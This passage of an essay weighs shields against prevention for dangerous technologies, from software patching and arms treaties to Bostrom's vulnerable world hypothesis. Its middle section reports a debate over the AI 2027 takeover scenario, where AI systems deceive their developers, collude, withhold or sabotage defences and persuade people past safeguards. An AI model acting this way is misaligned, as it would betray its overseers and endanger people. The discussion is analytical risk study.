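The case improves on Kurzweil's argument in that defenders didn't have to learn about the fault from a successful attack, because researchers found it and developers repaired it first. Twenty-five known break-ins among millions of exposed systems is an excellent result for ordinary software, but it would be 25 disasters by the standard Joy applied to replicators. The benefits were also uneven. A threat analyst told Alspach that the largest organisations install fixes immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses can't afford the staff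 to do so.

### Fixes that cause damage

Fast updates can also cause harm, a mild version of the autoimmune fault that Joy feared in Drexler's shield. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Automatic delivery, which normally makes such a defence fast, also spread the faulty update.

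An organisation that tests a fix before installing it has to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of an attack during testing. Suppose a bad update would cost an airline $50 million, and one more day of testing would lower the chance of one from 2% to 1%. The extra day saves $500,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $100 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that day is below 0.5%. AI that speeds up attacks raises that chance and pushes organisations towards installing fixes they have hardly tested.

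Suppliers can reduce the danger from a faulty update by updating a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers' computers and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. This works because a crash is obvious within minutes and people can restart the machines. The designers of a planetary shield against replicators could not release it in stages like this unless they could confine the first trial to one place.

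### When the attacker is the AI

The threats discussed so far come from people using AI against other people. Joy also feared the machines themselves, and Kurzweil largely gave up arguing for shields against them. He recommended technical defences against engineered germs and replicators, but wrote in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that no purely technical strategy would work against hostile AI, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" devised by a lesser one. He hoped instead that AI would reflect human values such as liberty and tolerance, and that people could make this more likely by practising those values themselves, though he admitted that this was vague.

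A more intelligent AI can't always overcome a defence. It still needs electricity to run, and its intelligence doesn't reduce the number of guesses needed to find a long random password. Guards have also held prisoners who were far better educated than they were. However, an AI that can't break a defence directly may persuade someone to let it through, or find a flaw that the designers never considered. The value of a shield against AI therefore depends on how much more capable the AI is than the defenders, and on whether the defenders have good AI of their own.

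### Could a well-defended world resist a takeover?

Both questions came up in an exchange in July 2025. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the darker one, a leading American company called OpenBrain builds superintelligent AI and wrongly believes it has made the AI safe. The AI gains the trust of business and government, combines with its Chinese counterpart, and eventually kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

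Vitalik Buterin, the founder of defensive accelerationism, accepted most of this story for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. He thought the scenario gave the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. Yet it also has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, Buterin argued, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He thought exterminating humanity would be much harder than the scenario suggested, though he did not expect humanity to win cleanly.

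Buterin concluded that people should mostly "armor the sheep" and do less to "hunt down all the wolves". A central authority that watched everyone for threats might fall under the control of a powerful AI, which would then have the world's best weapon. He wanted local bodies to run physical security and individuals to have AI systems loyal to them on their own machines. He also warned against relying on one dominant AI project and hoping it turned out well.

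Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed about the dominant project and that armour is preferable when people have the choice. But he pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour, and he considered superintelligence a threat of this kind. He argued that weaker AI systems might be hostile without causing disaster, but the most powerful ones at any given time had to be trustworthy.

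#### How far ahead the leader is

Kokotajlo conceded that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular plan, including a biological attack, if people prepared carefully, but he doubted that such an AI would exist. He thought the leading companies would merge with their competitors or crush them, and that a lead of even six months would probably be too large, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy that the weaker one had missed. He would have been more hopeful with several companies within three months of each other, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that.

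Whether six months is a long time depends on the speed of progress. If capability, measured on some scale, doubles every d months, a company that is L months ahead leads by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Buterin's picture is reasonable in the first case, but the second is close to the situation in which Kurzweil thought technical measures were hopeless.

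Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, gave a different reason not to worry about a six-month lead. If an AI needed factories and robot armies to take over, building them would take years. If it took two years, a rival six months behind would still have 18 months to catch up on its defences. This is a good reason to worry less about a takeover by military force, but it doesn't apply to a plan that needs little equipment.

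The PHP case supports Buterin's assumption for present systems. Two organisations reported the same fault on the same day, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models helped the PHP Foundation with defence. The suspected Chinese attackers also had AI tools from several companies. No single system was so far ahead that only it could find the flaw. However, Kokotajlo's prediction concerns a later period in which AI does the research and the leaders pull further ahead. We can't infer what a much stronger system might find alone from the flaws that present systems can all find.

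The case is less encouraging about how fast defenders can act. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, yet millions of systems were still potentially exposed nine days after the fixes came out. Filters and lamps, by contrast, need factories, installers and permission from building owners. Buterin could answer that an economy able to cover the countryside with factories would install them quickly, and no event in 2026 can test that. He acknowledged that his argument gets stronger the later superintelligence arrives, and Kokotajlo agreed.

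#### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, another researcher, objected that the defences would come from AI. If the best AI systems were all part of one hostile coalition, they could decline to invent defences that would stop them, or supply ones that didn't work. More AI companies might not help, because they train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of building a trustworthy AI. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If they all use the same method and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance is only 30%. Buterin's proposal to give everyone a loyal AI depends heavily on avoiding this kind of common-mode failure, because the AIs would protect nobody if the same hidden fault made them all disloyal.

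Davidson thought people could catch an AI that was holding back. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for another 50, and become suspicious if the AI missed a good idea. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicion would lead to action. He said outside experts could already list ways for OpenAI to limit its power, and few people treat the company's failure to adopt them as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's whole staff has far more influence over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this was true of a company whose staff distrusted their AI, but in his scenario the leadership trusts it.

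The PHP Foundation used AI to check and group reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every fix. This human involvement is a safeguard against sabotage, and it was practical for two flaws. It would be much less practical if AI found thousands of flaws a week and wrote repairs too complicated for people to follow. The PHP case is not evidence of whether an AI would sabotage such work, because nobody suspected the systems involved of trying.

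Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubted people's foresight. If defensive AI stays ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and why did nobody build it beforehand? The PHP case is a partial answer, since defenders with AI did get ahead of attackers. But they had a known program to search and a clear test of success, which those defending people against manipulation lack.

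#### Survival and victory

Kokotajlo accepted that some defences might prevent a quick extermination and that a real conflict would be messier than his scenario, but he didn't think this would be enough. If France had a power grid and computer networks that no AI could break into, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built with the combined industry of the United States and China. Buterin's hope that control of physical security would stay divided among many groups was partly an answer to this, because no single AI would then command such an army. Kokotajlo expected governments to hand control to the AI anyway, to avoid falling behind in the race and because they would believe it was safe.

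Rivalry among several hostile AIs might not protect people. Finnveden expected the AIs to cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with people instead, since humans have courts and contracts that make their promises more believable than those of an AI planning a coup. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answered that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, and that any tool it gave them for checking its honesty might be a trick. No system yet has the abilities these arguments assume.

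Kokotajlo proposed that countries jointly regulate the development of such AI. He thought this had a reasonable chance of working even if attackers generally have the advantage over defenders. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, doubted that a binding treaty was possible while the United States and China were racing each other and could each veto action by the UN Security Council.

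## Preventing the technology instead

Kokotajlo's proposal that countries jointly regulate the most powerful AI is a form of prevention. Joy thought prevention was the only realistic answer to AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. His essay sketches how people might give up these technologies.

### What Joy asked for

Joy wanted people to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge without ending science. He never listed which kinds, but he thought people could work out what to give up if they first agreed, as a species, on what they wanted and where they were heading.

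Inspectors would then check computer networks, laboratories and factories for the forbidden work. Companies would have to show them trade secrets, so Joy wanted new legal protection for intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. Joy cited Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped build the atomic bomb and later called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

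Joy pointed out that forbidden work is harder to detect the more it looks like permitted work. In 1945 governments could keep nuclear weapons research in a few national laboratories, and bomb tests gave off radioactivity that other countries could measure. But companies were developing Joy's three technologies for ordinary customers, so inspectors would need access to whole industries. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", though the treaty on biological weapons had no inspectors.

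### The treaty on biological weapons

Joy's main example of relinquishment was President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons. Joy explained that creating such weapons took an enormous effort but that terrorists and hostile states could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it didn't develop them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the ban to every country that joined.

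The United States gave up little by this decision, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its generals doubted that germs would be much use in battle. It also kept its defensive research, including work on vaccines, and the convention lets all its members do the same. Joy's best example of relinquishment therefore still allowed countries to work on shields.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, signed it and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines, did much of the work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

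In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and scientists argued about the cause for years. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Joy's essay, published eight years later, mentions none of this.

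Inspections might have reduced Soviet suspicion of the United States. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found that they had closed or taken up other work. Members of the convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets, and the convention still had no inspectors in 2025.

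The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cited, does have them. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but did not declare everything, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

Nixon's decision is good evidence that a country can safely give up a weapon it doesn't need. Joy's plan also depends on stopping countries that do want the weapon, and the Soviet programme is strong evidence that a treaty without inspections can't stop them.

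### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and no terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon.

The main physical obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium it needs. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind that sustains a chain reaction. That share is 3% to 5% in the fuel most power stations use, and usually about 90% in weapons. Making either material in quantity takes large, specialised plants. Inspectors can measure what goes into and out of them, and instruments around the world can detect a test explosion.

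Even this kind of accounting has limits. A large plant can separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors measured the flow to within 1%, they could miss 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

Scarce material is also not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. American promises of protection gave allies less reason to build their own bombs, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

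Germs are much harder to keep track of because they multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour could, with enough food, have 280 trillion descendants a day later. A thief therefore needs to take only a trace, and the laboratory may never notice the loss.

Prevention works best when only a few suppliers can provide something the technology needs, when outsiders can see the work, and when people would lose little by going without the technology.

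| Technology | Suppliers | How visible the work is | Peaceful value | Record of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few plants can make the material | Large plants and detectable tests | High for reactor fuel, low for weapons-grade uranium | Nine countries in eight decades |
| Chemical weapons | Many, though some ingredients are distinctive | Moderate | High for many of the ingredients | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria cheated |
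| Biological weapons | Many, and most germs occur in nature | Low, since the work resembles medical research | Very high for the equipment and knowledge | A huge Soviet programme ran in secret |
| Replicators | None yet | Probably very low | High for molecular manufacturing, low for free-living replicators | Untested |

### Drexler's case against stopping research

In 1986 Drexler considered several ways to stop nanotechnology and AI and concluded that all of them would fail. He argued that if individual scientists refused to do the work, others would do it. That is true when thousands of people have the skills, but refusal can work when very few do. Researchers who had been working towards mirror life helped persuade funders to stop paying for it.

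Local bans worried him more, because they would stop research only where the public had political power and let a more repressive country take the lead. He thought a democracy could resist a nuclear-armed occupier through strikes and guerrilla warfare, because nuclear weapons can't govern people. But a country with advanced nanotechnology or AI could rule or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis", so a ban in one country would disarm it and leave it no means of resistance.

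This argument depends on the technology giving its owner a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union gained no such advantage from its germ weapons, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear ones. Drexler's warning applies to assemblers and perhaps to superintelligent AI, but not to weapons that are as dangerous to their owners as to anyone else.

He had more sympathy for a worldwide treaty but saw no natural place to draw the line. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or commercial benefits. Inspectors would also have to find machines too small to see and software that anyone might be writing in a basement.

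Negotiators can avoid part of this problem by banning a product instead of a field. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but leaves microbiology legal, and a treaty could similarly ban free-living replicators while allowing molecular factories. Inspectors would still have to find the replicators. Drexler was only partly right about AI, because developers now train the most capable systems in huge data centres that are hard to hide, but a thief can copy a trained system onto other computers.

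Force was the last option Drexler considered. He objected that one power would have to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, stop its own research and then watch the whole world forever. This is a convincing objection to conquest, but force can also be much more limited, as in the attack on Iran's enrichment plants. Bombing is useful only against sites that spies can find.

### Would a ban disarm the wrong people?

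Max More, a philosopher who promoted using technology to overcome human limits, answered Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered so much in medicine and war. Governments hadn't stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and fairly easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping technologies that are easier to hide.

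But prevention requires only the agreement of those who could build the technology, or control over something they need to build it. The nuclear record is also better than More acknowledged. His objection is much stronger for technologies that any well-equipped university could develop.

Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it without ethical rules or regulation. Biopreparat fits this description, but it had a superpower's budget. Smaller groups find it much harder to work in secret. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines. Driving research underground can therefore work against small groups even when it fails against governments.

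More and Kurzweil also feared that responsible people would lose the knowledge needed for defence. More called partial relinquishment "unilateral disarmament" and wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster. Their argument makes sense if defenders need the dangerous technology itself, as Drexler's shield needed assemblers. It is a poor argument for making a more contagious virus, because air filters work without one. The convention's exception for defensive research largely answers this objection, although it also lets cheats claim that their work is defensive.

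More objected on moral grounds that Joy's plan would leave billions of people to suffer and die from diseases that the new technologies might cure. About 60 million people die each year. If a technology would prevent half of these deaths, a ten-year delay caused by relinquishment would lead to 300 million more deaths, equal to nearly 4% of the people now alive. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept that delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about four percentage points. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of extinction. If that was right, relinquishment would have to remove only about an eighth of the risk to justify the delay.

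More would not have accepted this calculation as decisive, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". But extinction would also end the search for knowledge that he valued. His objection works better against broad bans, which would give up many cures for a small gain in safety.

### What Joy left out of his forecast

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, argued that Joy had predicted the future from the technology alone and left out the governments, courts, companies and protest movements that shape how people use it. In 1940 a physicist predicted nuclear power packs for every home. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by 2000, but only about 100 were running by then. Costs, accidents, protests and regulation had held nuclear power back.

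Genetically modified crops were their most recent case. The industry seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years it faced European regulations, protests in India and boycotts in Asia. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated harvests.

They also pointed out that replicators depend on their surroundings. The first ones would be fragile and would probably need carefully controlled conditions, so people could limit their spread by changing those conditions. People have long limited the spread of disease this way, through measures such as sanitation and burial laws.

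Some of their technical forecasts have aged badly. They ridiculed the idea that computers would soon understand ordinary language, which AI systems now do well. Their social argument has lasted better, but most of their examples are products, such as maize, that companies had to sell to the public and consumers could boycott. Soviet citizens couldn't put that kind of pressure on Biopreparat, because they didn't know what it was doing.

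Brown and Duguid thought society would need new institutions, like the agencies that governments created to control nuclear power, and they accepted that Joy's warning might help bring them about. But they also warned that exaggerating a threat can do harm. Thomas Malthus calculated in 1798 that population could grow 256-fold in two centuries while food production grew only ninefold. The population has grown about sixfold since then, but his reasoning helped justify Britain's harsh Poor Laws. Brown and Duguid worried that exaggerating the dangers of new technology might persuade people to give up their civil liberties.

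### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers whether some technologies might be too dangerous for society in its present form. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

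Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, countries have no reliable way to solve their most serious common problems, and people have very different motives. A few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so it includes disasters that are not existential. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

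Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade his colleagues not to publish. He could hardly convince them without explaining why, and each explanation would spread the secret. The government might close every physics department, but students would wonder what it was hiding, and some would work it out. It couldn't control the materials either, because glass, metal and batteries were everywhere.

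Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive, since electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale prices. Luckily, the fissile material needed for a weapon is very hard to make.

#### Why stopping most attackers may not be enough

Suppose R people are willing to destroy civilisation and n of them would have to succeed. Nobody knows n for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that n is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. If N is the largest possible value of n, the chance that there are enough attackers is

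P = log R / log N

If one person in a million is willing, R is about 8,000. Halving R lowers P by only about 8% of its original value (log 2 / log 8,000), which is within Bostrom's range of 5% to 10%. To halve P, the authorities would have to stop all but about 90 of the 8,000. A shield that stopped half of the attacks would help just as little, so both strategies have to be very reliable against such a technology.

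Bostrom's general solution would require states to have policing good enough to stop almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and the world to have an authority able to make every state cooperate. Policing alone would not be enough if the danger came from governments that could gain by striking first.

The policing he describes might require everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check anything it flagged. At about $140 per person, watching everyone for a year would cost $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1% of world output. He argues that governments would have to build the system in advance, because a dangerous discovery might leave them only days or hours to respond.

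False alarms would be a serious problem. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even to stay within that limit, the system could wrongly accuse at most one person in 10,000.

#### Is the remedy worse than the danger?

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a dictator stay in power, and that a captured world government might never allow a better one to replace it. A permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. Like a shield against replicators, the system is therefore worth building only if it prevents more risk than it creates. Bostrom doesn't try to settle whether it would.

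The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. One reply draws on a planet that Nielsen imagines, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium under a thin protective crust. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, so they would have reason to think that nothing could burn their world. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole planet alight. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence about technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

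Whether a technology is ruinous also depends on the defences in place. Nielsen notes that a germ can cause a pandemic only if people's immune systems can't deal with it. Bostrom also accepts that a vulnerability can close once people have affordable protection. The hypothesis therefore supports very strong prevention only where no shield is good enough.

Both shields and preventive measures vary widely in how much surveillance they need, so surveillance is not a reason to prefer shields in general. The active shield against replicators would need about as much as Bostrom's policing, while air filters need none. Nuclear inspections, a form of prevention, cover a few hundred sites and leave most people alone.

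### Mixed strategies

Few people in this dispute relied on only one strategy. Kurzweil rejected broad bans but supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against replicators that can survive in the natural environment. Max More accepted voluntary limits of this kind where safer methods existed. Joy himself later supported defences against viruses.

Drexler wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until the shields were ready. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* adds regulators to his plan for limited assemblers, which would make only products that had passed inspection.

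Bostrom thinks giving up technological progress altogether would be nearly impossible and would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research. He also suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories and licences for amateur genetic engineers.

Delaying a dangerous technology is most useful when someone spends the time building a shield against it. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. If a shield could be ready in 30 years, the ban is a reasonable way to wait for it. If no shield is possible, the ban has to be far more reliable.

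### When to prevent and when to shield

These cases suggest when to use each strategy. Prevention makes sense if few people can make the technology, outsiders can see them doing so, and the world would lose little without it. A shield makes sense if many people or nature could cause the harm, and if the defence is safe and good enough to keep the damage tolerable. Both are needed if neither would stop every attack, and the time gained by prevention should be used to improve the shield. If a single failure could be irreversible and no adequate shield is likely soon, prevention deserves priority even if it has serious drawbacks, provided it doesn't create an equally large danger.

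Using lasers to enrich uranium is a fairly easy case for prevention. Bostrom would discourage research on it because it could allow smaller plants that use less energy, which would be harder to find. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would weaken the main obstacle to making a bomb. Missile defences can't make up for this, since some missiles would get through and a terrorist could smuggle a bomb in by ship. Few organisations have the skills to develop the technology, so governments could restrict it. But American regulators licensed a commercial plant in 2012, though its owners never built it.

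An engineered contagious virus is hard to prevent because thousands of laboratories have useful equipment, the work looks like ordinary medical research, and giving up biotechnology would lead to many deaths. Prevention therefore has to concentrate on the steps that are easiest to control. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for all laboratories, which would no longer own DNA synthesis machines themselves. A government could evade this by keeping its own machines, as the Soviet Union evaded the Biological Weapons Convention, but a small group would find it much harder.

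Some attempts would still succeed, so people would also need filters, respirators and early detection. Suppose these took ten years to put in place and, without controls on DNA, attackers would release a dangerous virus once every two years on average. The chance of finishing before the first release would be less than 1%. If the controls cut the rate to once every twenty years, the chance would rise to about 61%.
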